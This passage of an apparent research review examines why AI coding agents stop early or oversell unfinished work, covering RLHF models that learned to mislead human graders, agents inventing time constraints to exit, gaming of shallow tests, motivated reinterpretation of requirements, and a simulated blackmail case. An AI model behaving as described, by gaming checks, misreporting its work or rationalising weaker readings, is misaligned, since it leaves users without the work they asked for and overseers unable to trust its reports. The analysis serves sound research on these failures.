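An earlier experiment suggests that people are vulnerable in much the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates people's judgements. In a pilot study, people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. The researchers therefore gave a small coding model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, out of an average of 34. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.59 against 0.63).

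Ten students with programming experience then judged programs written by the model before and after training. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the earlier programs and 47.9% of the later ones. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the higher acceptance rate.

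Errors in the programs written after training were harder to notice. A wrong program from before training typically failed the first test a student wrote, but some of the later ones passed all three to five tests a student tried. The later code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied more on their tests, which it could pass. One later program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the student's first test.

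Wen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model against the full set of tests. Its programs became more correct, and its incorrect programs misled people far less often. This comparison is the study's best evidence that the shallow grader caused the problem.

The other half of the study, on answering questions about long stories, has held up less well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or word fragments), so the model usually lacked the information needed to answer correctly. It also left the story out of the input to the model that supplied the reward. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and reran one of the two question-answering set-ups with a newer model, and accuracy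 rose along with the reward. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting texts short is common in training, and that a judge without the full story resembles a person with too little time to read it.

The criticism is weaker for the programming result. The code had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. They ran only small checks on that half and did not repeat the human judgements for either half. The programming result is also more relevant to coding agents, although it comes from a small model that wrote single programs for a deliberately shallow grader. It shows how a shallow grader can affect a model, but does not measure how shallow the graders of current agents are.

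### Habits or a deliberate aim

None of this shows that an agent wants reward, or wants to look good. Alex Turner made the general objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), arguing that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Rewarding a robot for picking up litter makes it better at recognising litter and more inclined to go and get it, but the robot need not come to value the reward itself.

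The objection is right about what the reward calculation proves. Training favours stopping at 12 whatever the agent intends, even if it has no concept of a grader. The calculation therefore explains why work that merely looks finished would become common, but it doesn't show whether the agent is trying to make it look finished.

Greenblatt largely agrees. He thinks that much, possibly most, of the behaviour comes from "a kludge of motivations that perform well in training" rather than one coherent aim. He gives the asynchronous conversion as a possible example. Training may have punished the agent for making tests fail and for changing existing tests, which is a common way to cheat. An agent with both aversions would leave the old functions alone because the tests depended on them. It would end up with an unfinished conversion and passing tests without having planned to deceive anybody.

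Two of his other observations seem to support the explanation that the agents act from habit. They admitted the gaps when he asked, which a determined deceiver would avoid, and their conduct never became arbitrarily extreme. But an agent that wanted approval might also confess under direct questioning if it expected a false answer to bring more disapproval. The behaviour he describes doesn't settle which explanation is right.

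The two possibilities make different predictions. An agent that habitually stops when the visible tests pass would stop at 12 even if the developer said a colleague would open all 40 places. An agent that aims for approval would convert all 40. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this general kind on versions of OpenAI's o3 model.

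Future agents may aim more deliberately to look successful, because language models have read about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts, and training can strengthen their reasoning about a grader. *Physics of RL* finds, in a mathematical toy model, that more varied training tasks favour such reasoning over separate habits. A habit helps only on the tasks it suits, while working out what the grader rewards helps on all of them. Because the model is simplified, the result is only weak evidence about how much any current agent reasons this way.

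Researchers also disagree about how widely Turner's objection applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The answer may depend on the algorithm. A system that plans by predicting the reward of each move uses those predictions to choose, but the training described here only makes rewarded actions more likely.

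Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), describes agents that try to do well only in ways that somebody might check. He also lists other reasons agents might do worse on unchecked work, which would look similar from outside. An agent may be trying hard but lack good methods for work on which it never received feedback. It may make little effort on such work. If training penalises long outputs and checks them poorly, a short, superficial job may earn the most reward.

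### Greenblatt's forecasts

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated a 70% chance or so that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using agents. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree about the result.

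These expectations fit his explanation. Customers notice missing work when a program doesn't run, so developers have a commercial reason to fix it and a signal to train on. They get a much weaker signal when a report is slightly too favourable or research is subtly poor.

There was some improvement within weeks. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.8, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, that the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. Its system card still listed cases in which the model fabricated information, ignored corrections and skipped easy checks. Even Claude Opus 5, the least misleading model in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, misreported most of the reviews it left incomplete.

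That makes near-elimination by April 2027 look doubtful for large file reviews, though Greenblatt's forecasts cover different work. He predicted how future agents would behave on tasks about as hard for them as his own tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Agents could therefore improve a great deal on any fixed benchmark while people who give them tasks at the limit of their ability still see much the same behaviour.

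## The view that agents stop when more effort stops paying

Each step of a task uses tokens and brings the run closer to any limit the developers have set. If training penalizes token use, or gives no reward to runs that hit the limit, an agent can learn to stop once further work would lower its expected reward. It could learn this without any tendency to make its work look good. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1950s, mostly with buyers and sellers, and their results help show when these incentives alone would lead an agent to leave work unfinished.

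### The seller with a deadline

In the appendix to his 1955 article, Simon worked out how the seller of a house should set the lowest acceptable price. Each day the seller sets this minimum and takes the highest offer above it. If there is no such offer, the seller keeps the house until the next day. The best minimum is the amount the seller can expect to get by not selling today and choosing well on every later day.

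The calculation starts from the last day, when the seller will take anything. Suppose one offer arrives each day and is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. The last day's offer will average $15,000, so on the day before, the seller should accept anything above that. Two days before the last, a seller who waits has an equal chance of getting an acceptable offer the next day, averaging $17,500, or of selling on the last day for an average of $15,000, so the lowest acceptable price is $16,250. Three days before the last, it is about $16,950. The seller's aspiration level falls because the deadline is approaching, even if the offers have been no worse than expected.

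Simon doubted that real sellers do this, because they would need almost complete information about the offers on every later day. He expected them to start with a high price, watch the offers, and adjust until they accepted one. Artinger and colleagues describe used-car dealers who behave much like this. Nearly all start high and cut the price at fixed intervals until the car sells. Two almost identical cars at one dealership can have different prices because one has been there longer.

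Simon's 1956 article made the idea depend less on calculation. As Artinger and colleagues summarise it, an organism with very limited mental abilities can survive by satisficing if its strategy suits its environment. Training could give a coding agent such a strategy. The agent would not have to calculate the value of continuing, because training would already have reinforced the stopping points that earned reward.

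### When to stop a costly search

The problem is simpler if examining each option takes effort and there is no deadline. Suppose a searcher examines options one at a time, spending effort c on each. Each option's quality, x, is drawn independently from a distribution the searcher knows.

The future looks the same after every draw, so one threshold, z, is right throughout. At the threshold, the searcher gains nothing on average by looking once more. Another look brings a gain of x − z if the next option is better than z, and no gain otherwise, so z has to satisfy

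c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

The left side is the cost of one more look, and the right side is the expected gain over z. The searcher should accept the first option above z.

If quality is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of beating z is 1 − z, and the average gain from doing so is (1 − z)/2. The expected gain is therefore (1 − z)²/2. With c = 0.02, this gives (1 − z)² = 0.04, so z = 0.8. One option in five is good enough, and the search takes five draws on average. Being less demanding or more demanding leaves the searcher worse off:

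| Rule | Average draws | Average quality accepted | Quality minus search cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the first option | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Accept anything above 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Accept only above 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

If each draw subtracted 0.08 from the payoff instead, the threshold would fall to 0.6 and the average search would take 2.5 draws. An observer who didn't know the deduction had increased would think the searcher had become careless.

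### Is satisficing just maximising with costs counted?

The ideal searcher in this example takes the first option above a fixed level, as a satisficer does. Economists could therefore treat satisficing as maximisation with the cost of search included. George Stigler did so in an influential 1961 article about buying a second-hand car, in which the buyer searches until the cost of looking further equals the return.

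In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". He conceded that adjusting aspiration levels might, in the long run, lead to the same choices as optimal search. But he still objected that people rarely have the information to calculate a threshold such as 0.8, so they have to set an aspiration level without it.

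Whether this difference matters depends on what a theory of choice is for. Artinger and colleagues quote the economist Milton Friedman's argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are accurate enough. By that standard, a satisficer who stops where a maximiser would stop does not count against a theory that assumes maximising. But Simon wanted to explain how people decide as well as what they choose.

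In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher Schmidtz (1992) agreed with Simon on this point. A satisficer and a maximiser who accounts for the effort of searching may stop at the same option, but for different reasons. Schmidtz added that finding the best stopping point can itself take too much effort. To know when to stop looking for a better toothpaste, a shopper would need to know the odds of finding one, and few people care enough about toothpaste to research those odds.

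Schmidtz nevertheless thought that satisficing usually serves a larger maximising aim. Someone who buys the first satisfactory house has more time for everything else. He mentioned an acquaintance who listed the features he wanted and resolved to take the first house with at least 85% of them. The first one he saw scored 85%, and he bought it.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended the stronger claim that satisficing can be rational in itself. *Two Views of Satisficing* (Slote, 2004) distinguishes this minority view from the common one, that satisficing is rational only as a means to some larger optimum. In one of his examples, retold in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), getting more costs nothing. A person has had a good lunch and is reasonably content, but would still enjoy a chocolate bar that is available nearby for free. It seems implausible that the person would be wrong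 to leave it.

In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, Byron explains why this is puzzling. Suppose someone has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and prefers the Zinfandel. Slote holds that they can rationally open the Shiraz if it is good enough. But if the preference already reflects every reason for choosing, it is hard to see what reason could favour the Shiraz. Byron suggests one possible answer: rationality, like moral duty, may require a certain amount and leave anything beyond it optional. In an earlier article, *Satisficing and optimality* (1998), he argued that satisficing has no consistent place in theories that limit reason to finding means to given ends.

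Tucker, in *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, distinguishes satisficing from motivated submaximization, in which a person wants as much of something as possible but takes less because getting more has a drawback. He uses "satisficing" only for people who aim at enough purely for its own sake. He sets aside Simon's sense of the word, a rule for ending a search, which philosophers generally accept as reasonable. A coding agent that converts 12 places and stops because tokens are expensive is not satisficing in Tucker's sense. It is satisficing in Simon's sense only if it compares the work with an acceptable level, rather than weighing the cost of continuing.

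These possibilities predict different behaviour. If a developer credibly tells an agent that tokens are free, it should work for longer if it weighs costs. If it has a fixed aspiration level, it should stop where it did before, unless the news changes that level.

### Searching by appearances

The stopping rule assumes the searcher can see how good each option is. Suppose instead that the searcher sees only apparent quality, which is again uniform between 0 and 1. Half the options are exactly as good as they look. In the other half, true quality is unrelated to apparent quality and averages 0.5.

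A searcher that trusts appearances still sets the threshold at 0.8 and examines five options on average. The option it accepts appears to be worth 0.9 on average, but its true quality averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. After search costs of 0.10, the searcher is left with 0.60 instead of the 0.80 it expects. If appearances carried no information, it would be left with 0.40, less than the 0.48 it would get by taking the first option.

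Knowing that appearances are only half reliable barely helps a searcher. It would do best to accept an apparent quality of about 0.72, because a good appearance is worth less to it, but that would raise its result only from 0.60 to 0.61. Most of the loss comes from seeing the options badly, so a better stopping rule can't recover much of it.

Coding agents have a further problem because they create their options instead of finding them. If passing 12 tests and writing a confident message is the way to make the work look acceptable with the least effort, an agent that weighs effort against reward will tend to do that. The grader's weaknesses determine which work the agent can skip without losing reward, and the effort that work requires gives the agent a reason to skip it.

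### Charging for length

Developers can put a price on effort directly by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. Long runs are slow and expensive, so they have a practical reason to do this. Suppose that in the shop example, a run that converts only the 12 tested places uses 10,000 tokens and one that converts all 40 uses 30,000. The penalty is 0.005 per thousand tokens. Both runs pass the 12 tests, so they score

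- partial job: 1 − 10 × 0.005 = 0.95
- full job: 1 − 30 × 0.005 = 0.85.

The partial job wins even if the agent never breaks a test by doing more.

Training that compares each attempt with the group's average can magnify a gap as small as 0.10, because some common methods divide each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the scores. If half the attempts score 0.95 and half score 0.85, the results are +1 and −1, the same as if half had scored 1 and half had scored 0. On tasks where every attempt passes the tests, a small length penalty can therefore strongly influence what the agent learns.

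The result reverses if the grader checks all the work. Suppose it awards 1/40 for each correct conversion. The partial job then scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, while the full job still scores 0.85. With these token counts and this grader, no length penalty makes stopping at 12 the highest-scoring choice. The two jobs score the same only at 0.035 per thousand tokens, seven times the original penalty, and by then both score −0.05, so the agent would do better to do nothing.

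A penalty can still lead the agent to skip difficult parts of a task. Each conversion earns 0.025, which equals the penalty for 5,000 tokens at the original rate. If an awkward page takes 6,000 tokens to convert, the penalty is 0.03, so the agent scores higher by skipping the page. This fits Greenblatt's observation that agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a task. It doesn't explain why they skipped parts that were hard to check, which again suggests that the grader is a cause.

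### The risk of running out of room

A limit on the length of a run creates a different incentive to stop early. The run may end after a set number of actions (a step limit) or when the transcript fills the context window (truncation). In either case, the agent may not get to write its closing message, and a grader may fail the run however much work it contains.

Suppose the grader pays 1/40 for each conversion but gives 0 to any run that hits the limit. After k conversions, the agent can stop and collect k/40. If the next conversion has a probability h of hitting the limit, then doing it and stopping there is worth (1 − h)(k + 1)/40 on average. This is more than k/40 only if

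h < 1/(k + 1).

With 12 places done, another conversion is worth the risk if h is below about 7.7%. With 30 done, h has to be below about 3.2%. The agent has more to lose as it completes more of the task, so the same risk can be acceptable early in a run and too high later.

A length penalty makes the partial job best only when the grader overlooks the missing work, but the risk of truncation can make it best even when the grader counts every place correctly. This risk is a bigger problem for an agent that can't see how much room it has left. An agent told that it had space for another 100,000 tokens could safely continue, because the risk h would be practically zero. Without that information, it has to allow for the limit being close.

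### Agentic "laziness"

Anthropic has described this behaviour and an attempt to reduce it by telling a model how much room it had in its context window. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the term agentic "laziness" for models that stop work prematurely, give incomplete answers or cut corners. It reports that as models became more capable, their runs during reinforcement learning reached the context window limit more often. Haiku 4.5 had a 200,000-token window at release.

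Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 with precise information about how much of its context window it had used. The model learned when and how to wrap up as the limit approached, and to reason more persistently when the limit was further away. Anthropic found that this, combined with other measures, helped limit laziness. Anthropic also lists this "context awareness" as a feature of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

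This result supports the view that agents stop when more effort isn't worth it more directly than observations of agents in use do, because Anthropic changed what the model knew about the limit and the model's persistence changed too. The calculation about truncation also predicts this result. But Anthropic did not separate the effect of context awareness from the effects of the other measures, so it is unclear how much of the laziness came from uncertainty about the limit. An agent that learns to wrap up in time also still can't complete a task that is too long for the window. It can report what is missing, but it may not do so.

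### Stopping near the limit and well before it

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes similar behaviour in later models. Claude Opus 4.5 would often finish just before it ran out of context. He suggests that it may have learned to finish before compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of the transcript with a summary to make room, because long runs would have been risky if the harness in training did this badly or not at all. He also suggests that a length penalty may have encouraged it to finish sooner. He infers both explanations from how the agents behaved.

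The truncation explanation fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. Its context window holds a million tokens, but Greenblatt usually saw the problem begin at around 500,000 to 700,000. If the agent had accurate information about its limit, it would have had little reason to stop early to avoid truncation with at least 300,000 tokens left. A length penalty or a habit learned on shorter runs could explain stopping at that point. The agent might also have lost track of the task in such a long transcript.

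Greenblatt writes that after a certain point, an agent often seemed "desperate to exit". It gave reasons for stopping that contradicted its instructions, and it did any further tasks as minimally as possible. When asked about the time constraints it had invented, the agent said it had been looking for an excuse to exit. Greenblatt gives this answer little weight because the model probably has no better access to its motives than another model reading the same transcript would.

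Greenblatt also found that when he gave an agent a real budget, it would cite the budget as an excuse to stop early. He recommends setting budgets higher than one would otherwise like and avoiding any hint that the work is urgent. Agents that have learned to limit their effort would likely use budgets this way, since a budget reminds them to do less. But an agent that stopped for another reason could give the same excuse.

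Some of the evidence is hard to explain by effort alone. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.6 a very thorough checklist to complete before finishing, it spent too long on unproductive steps. An agent with a strong general aversion to long runs would probably have rushed through them. He also found that starting a new agent with an empty context window often helped get the remaining work done. The new agent had both more room and a fresh view of the task, so this result doesn't show whether the first agent stopped because continuing took too much effort or because it had lost track of the work.

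Agents that stop very early are also hard for this view to explain. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the agent that opened one proof out of 240 can't have been close to running out of room. Fu calls early stopping a misjudged stopping criterion, and cites an account in which agents tend to declare a task done at the first sign of progress, such as a passing test or an applied patch, however much work remains. A length penalty could encourage this, but only if the grader also accepted that first sign as enough.

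Different causes of early stopping should leave different patterns of unfinished work. An agent that has learned to avoid truncation should stop after roughly the same amount of work whatever the task's size, and so leave more undone on larger tasks, even when the grader checks everything. An agent responding to a length penalty should skip the work that earns the least reward per token. If agents instead stop as soon as the visible checks pass, however much work that takes, the grader is probably the more important cause. Varying the number of errors in a task can help tell these patterns apart.

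## The view that agents accept a weaker reading of the task

An agent may also change its mind about what the task requires as it works, and stop because it believes it has met those requirements. Wang and Zhang's account of specification satisficing is the most precise version of this view. In their account, the agent considers a choice that meets a requirement but settles for one that doesn't.

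### An added premise

Wang and Zhang define "accepts" by what the agent believes when it commits to a choice. Let D be the task description, r a requirement in it, and B the agent's beliefs at that moment, including its own conclusions. In specification satisficing, the agent's choice meets r if B is true, but doesn't meet r given D alone. The reason is the set of premises in B that make the choice acceptable but don't follow from D. The agent therefore sees no unmet requirement, although anyone comparing its code with D would find one.

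Suppose a task asks for an export of every order a customer has placed. Each of the four kinds of reason would let the agent export less:

| Kind of reason | Premise the agent adds |
|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | "Every order" means every completed order |
| Narrowed scope | No customer has more than 100 orders, so one page of results is enough |
| Lowered standard | The past year's orders are good enough for a first version |
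| Perceived conflict | Old orders contain addresses, and the task also asks for privacy |

### The cattrs case

Wang and Zhang's main example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long software tasks. An agent running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects with typed fields. When some fields fail to convert, the feature should still convert the others and return a record of both groups. The record needs a method called refine, which the task describes as "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". Structured fields are those that have already converted.

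Suppose field a has converted to 1, while b and c have failed, and a user calls refine with new values for a and b. Field b should take its new value, and a should stay at 1.

The agent first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which meets the requirement. It then noticed that a failed field with no new data, like c, would lose its original error. The task didn't require keeping that error, but the agent tried to preserve it by merging the whole original input with the new data. This second design kept the error on c but let the new value of a overwrite the 1.

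The agent saw the problem, calling the merge "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". It decided to interpret the phrase as meaning that the structured fields remain in the result, which made the merge acceptable. The agent implemented the merge and failed two of the 69 evaluation tests, so the task counted as failed.

The agent could meet both aims. In a run where Wang and Zhang got it to reconsider, it kept the original input but applied new data only to the failed fields. This preserved both the converted values and the old error, and passed all 69 tests. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain the failure. Saving effort might explain it, at least in part, because the agent also described merging as the "simplest implementation".

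### Why a second look often fails

An agent that still holds the added premise when it reviews its code will compare the code with its own reading of the requirement and find nothing wrong. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own code over 5 to 15 requests, similarly reports that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

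Self-review has other weaknesses. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct in text from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models distinguished working patches from broken ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation, but less well in the conversation where they had written them. These biases affect mistakes of every kind, so failed self-review isn't in itself evidence of specification satisficing.

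### Reporting departures as an adviser

Wang and Zhang designed a method called SATISFIX to bring out the added premise without asking the agent to call its choice a mistake. It intervenes once, just before the agent writes code, when the agent has made many of its decisions but built nothing on them. It has three steps:

1. The agent receives a message that purports to come from the project's maintainers, who may revise the task description. The message asks where the agent concluded that it could handle a requirement differently from what the task states. For each case, the agent gives the requirement, its choice and its reason.
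2. A second message admits that the first did not come from the maintainers, apologises, and states that the task has not changed. It asks the agent to list alternatives to each reported choice and plan how to check it against the description, without settling anything yet.
3. A third message asks the agent to carry out the checks, keep or change each choice, and complete the task.

A developer who thinks a requirement has been met has nothing to report about it, but someone advising on the wording does, because the maintainers would want to know where the description and the code will differ. In the cattrs case, the agent reported that its merge "violates a strict reading" of the requirement and that the wording was ambiguous. When it reread the task, it concluded that refine should not change structured fields.

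The timing matters because an early decision can shape everything the agent does afterwards, and that decision may be wrong. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for evidence. When the model's internal states were similar across runs by the fourth step, the runs tended to have similar lengths. But the states were about as similar on questions the agent consistently got wrong as on those it got right.

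### What SATISFIX improved

Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with the unmodified agent and three existing methods of self-correction. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its work over several rounds. DeCRIM has it break the task into a list of requirements and check each one, and ProgCo has it write and run a verification program. The DeepSWE results with GPT-5.6-Luna are averages over four runs:

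| Method | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 44.25% | 49.0 | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | 44.25% | 47.9 | $0.65 |
| ProgCo | 46.24% | 51.1 | $0.81 |
| Self-Refine | 46.24% | 70.2 | $2.02 |
| SATISFIX | 50.22% | 58.6 | $0.90 |

The DeCRIM result is the most telling evidence for this view. Going through the requirements one by one didn't help at all, as one would expect if the agent checked each requirement against its own reading of it.

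SATISFIX solved about seven more tasks per run than the unmodified agent. Over four runs each, both had standard deviations of nearly three percentage points. The six-point gain is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not luck. The four-point lead over Self-Refine is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so it is less certain.

On DeepSWE, DeepSeek V4 Flash also rose from 53.3% to 57.1% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42.3% to 47.8%. On the 51 hard tasks of a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, all five models Wang and Zhang tried solved two to six more tasks. The fact that all the models improved is more convincing than the size of any one gain.

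Extra work doesn't easily explain these results. Self-Refine used more steps than SATISFIX and solved fewer tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Flash took fewer steps with SATISFIX (131.6) than without it (152.9). At least some of the failures therefore had a cause other than the agent stopping too soon.

Wang and Zhang also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, but ran each version only once. The full method solved 56 of the 113 tasks in its first run. When they asked the same question directly, without the adviser role, the agent solved 49, as many as the unmodified agent in its first run. It solved 54 with the adviser's report but no reconsideration, and 50 when an ordinary request to look for mistakes replaced both. The adviser role probably matters, though a gap of seven tasks between single runs could be partly chance. The two-task gap is very weak evidence of whether the reconsideration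 helps.

### How often agents report such choices

GPT-5.6-Luna's reports contained 90 cases of specification satisficing, in 61 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash's reports contained 227 cases, in 105 tasks. The most common reason was reinterpretation for GPT-5.6-Luna (36 cases) and narrowed scope for DeepSeek (95 cases). Lowered standards accounted for 19 of GPT-5.6-Luna's cases and 32 of DeepSeek's.

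These counts probably overstate how often agents commit to a weaker choice. They include cases where the agent was still undecided, and asking an agent for departures may prompt it to find some. Two other coding agents assigned the labels, and one author checked only the cases where the two disagreed. The labels describe what the agent reported and don't establish that its final code would have broken a requirement.

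The pass rates provide a better test. If specification satisficing were the main cause of failure, the unmodified agent should do worse on tasks where such choices turn up. With GPT-5.6-Luna it did slightly better, solving 47.1% of those 61 tasks and 40.9% of the other 52, so much of what goes wrong on DeepSWE must have other causes. But SATISFIX helped mainly on the 61 tasks, as the theory predicts. It raised the pass rate on them by 8.6 points, to 55.7%, and on the rest by 1.4 points.

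The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash are mixed. On the 68 tasks where the agent reconsidered one or two such choices, SATISFIX solved 67.6% and the unmodified agent 51.1%. On the 36 tasks with three or more, SATISFIX solved 44.4% and the unmodified agent 54.2%. Wang and Zhang suggest that reconsidering many choices at once may help less because the agent has built its plan on them. A long list of choices may also mean the run was already going badly. The list and the SATISFIX result come from the same run, while the comparison figure averages four separate runs of the unmodified agent.

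### Why Wang and Zhang distinguish it from reward hacking

Wang and Zhang's distinction depends on whether the agent can observe the signal it is exploiting. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates reward hacking with coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and reports that frontier models often cheated. In the cattrs case, by contrast, the agent settled on its reading of the task before writing any code, so it had no test result to exploit.

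The distinction holds within a run, but it doesn't explain where the habit came from. If graders in training often accepted weaker readings, training would have reinforced the reasoning that led to them. "Likely acceptable" also sounds like a guess about someone's standards, much like the guesses Fu describes. Specification satisficing could therefore be one form of learned apparent success, even when the agent isn't thinking about a grader.

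### Reasons or excuses

Wang and Zhang's definition requires the agent to have a reason, but the reason need not have caused the choice. An agent could choose the easier design first and then find a reading of the task that allows it.

Training can produce this kind of reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model to prefer options such as immediate payoffs, then gave it written principles that favoured waiting. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and justified this by misreading them or playing down the conflict. In one case, it defended taking the smaller immediate reward by suggesting that it might not need the larger one in a year. Howe and Carroll distinguish such motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A transcript can accurately record reasoning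 whose conclusion was fixed from the start. An agent could therefore sincerely accept a weaker reading that it reached because training favoured the result.

A model's decision can sometimes come before its written reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could usually predict from two small models' internal activity whether they would use a tool, before the models had written any reasoning. Altering that activity often reversed the decision, and the reasoning then tended to justify the new one. When asked to play "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it couldn't. After the intervention, it reasoned that the request called for setting the volume to 100. The intervention that caused this reinterpretation does not appear in the model's reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and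 Belkin (2026) similarly predicted whether small models would switch to an answer suggested by a hint, before the models began to reason.

Written reasoning can also change what a model does. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an agent finding its way through a grid. They added to its reasoning a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. This switched the preferred move in every case where the agent had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence switched it in only 9.6% of cases. Even so, the agent's preference usually settled about halfway through its reasoning, well before it stated a decision.

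A more direct test of a stated reason is to remove it, let the model continue many times, and see whether the decision changes. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* for models that used blackmail in a simulated company. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, so they look more like later rationalisations than causes. Wang and Zhang didn't run this test on their agents' reasons.

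*Why do models task game* describes a case closer to the cattrs one. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a check that would run on "all Python files in src/" and block a commit if it found type errors. The code already contained 258 type errors. In 69 of 100 runs the agent didn't fix them, typically because it wrote a check that covered only the files in the current commit. It often took "all" files to mean all those in that commit. It also seemed unworried about being found out, and reasoned that a grader who disagreed would send the work back.

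Two runs of another task in the same study suggest that some of the reasons agents give are excuses and others are not. The agent had to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked. In one run, it met the time limit by changing the output, and reasoned that the instructions "don't explicitly say the output must match". It stopped doing this when the researchers reran the decision after telling it that an automatic test of speed and output was active again, so its reading of the instructions evidently depended on nobody checking. In the other run, an unreliable timer and some motivated arithmetic led the agent to believe it had probably met the limit. With the test restored, it still submitted the work in 55 of 57 reruns, compared with 73 of 96 without the test.

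SATISFIX provides indirect evidence that some reasons do affect the agent's choice, because an agent looking only for an excuse could have kept its choice and found another excuse. But the messages may also have led the agent to expect closer scrutiny. *Why did my model do that* makes the general point that changing the prompt or environment is the most effective way to test a suspected motive, but it is hard to know exactly what the change altered.

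A cleaner test would reword the requirement to rule out the weaker reading. Suppose the cattrs task had said that new data must never change a converted field. An agent that had only misjudged the original wording should then have kept its first design, while one that mainly favored the simplest implementation would probably have merged anyway and given another reason.

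## The view that agents cannot tell their work is unfinished

An agent may also stop because everything it has checked looks right. If so, its closing message is an honest mistake, and it would have kept working had it known what was missing. Studies have found that agents are bad at judging code, which supports this explanation. The explanation is weaker where agents have clear evidence of a problem and don't act on it.

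### Tests that miss the mistake

Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon describe the BOBA-Bench benchmark in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. The agent gets each request in a fresh conversation, works on the code it left after the previous request, and submits when it believes it has finished. Hidden tests then score the code, but the agent never learns the result.

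On average, the ten models completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of the 20-request chains. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete all 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The models got through 39% of the chains without a failure, and in roughly another 12% they had corrected their failures by the end. The drop from 95% to 51% is therefore no bigger than small, uncorrected errors would produce, and it doesn't show that agents judge their work badly.

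Agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% versus 8.6%). Agents tested what they had written, so their tests probably missed anything they had misunderstood or overlooked. Lack of room is unlikely to have caused the failures, since each request started in a fresh conversation and the agents had no limit on model calls.

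One failure involved cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 asked for three decorators, labels that a programmer puts above a function, each of which had to turn the function into a command. Request 9 asked for a way to stack all three on one function. GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour it should keep, saw that the decorators were new, and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them, and two no longer worked when used alone. The visible tests for that part of the library passed, so it submitted its work. The agent had read the old code and seen what each decorator did, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the failure.

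In 44% of chains that failed, the agent first failed by breaking something that had worked before. A model that labelled the failures classified only about 14% of them as leaving out part of the request. BOBA-Bench is therefore better evidence about undetected mistakes than about unfinished work. A second model reran the doubtful cases and traced 795 of the 4,787 failures, about 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it. Agents could not have reliably detected these failures by checking their own work.

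### Judging finished code

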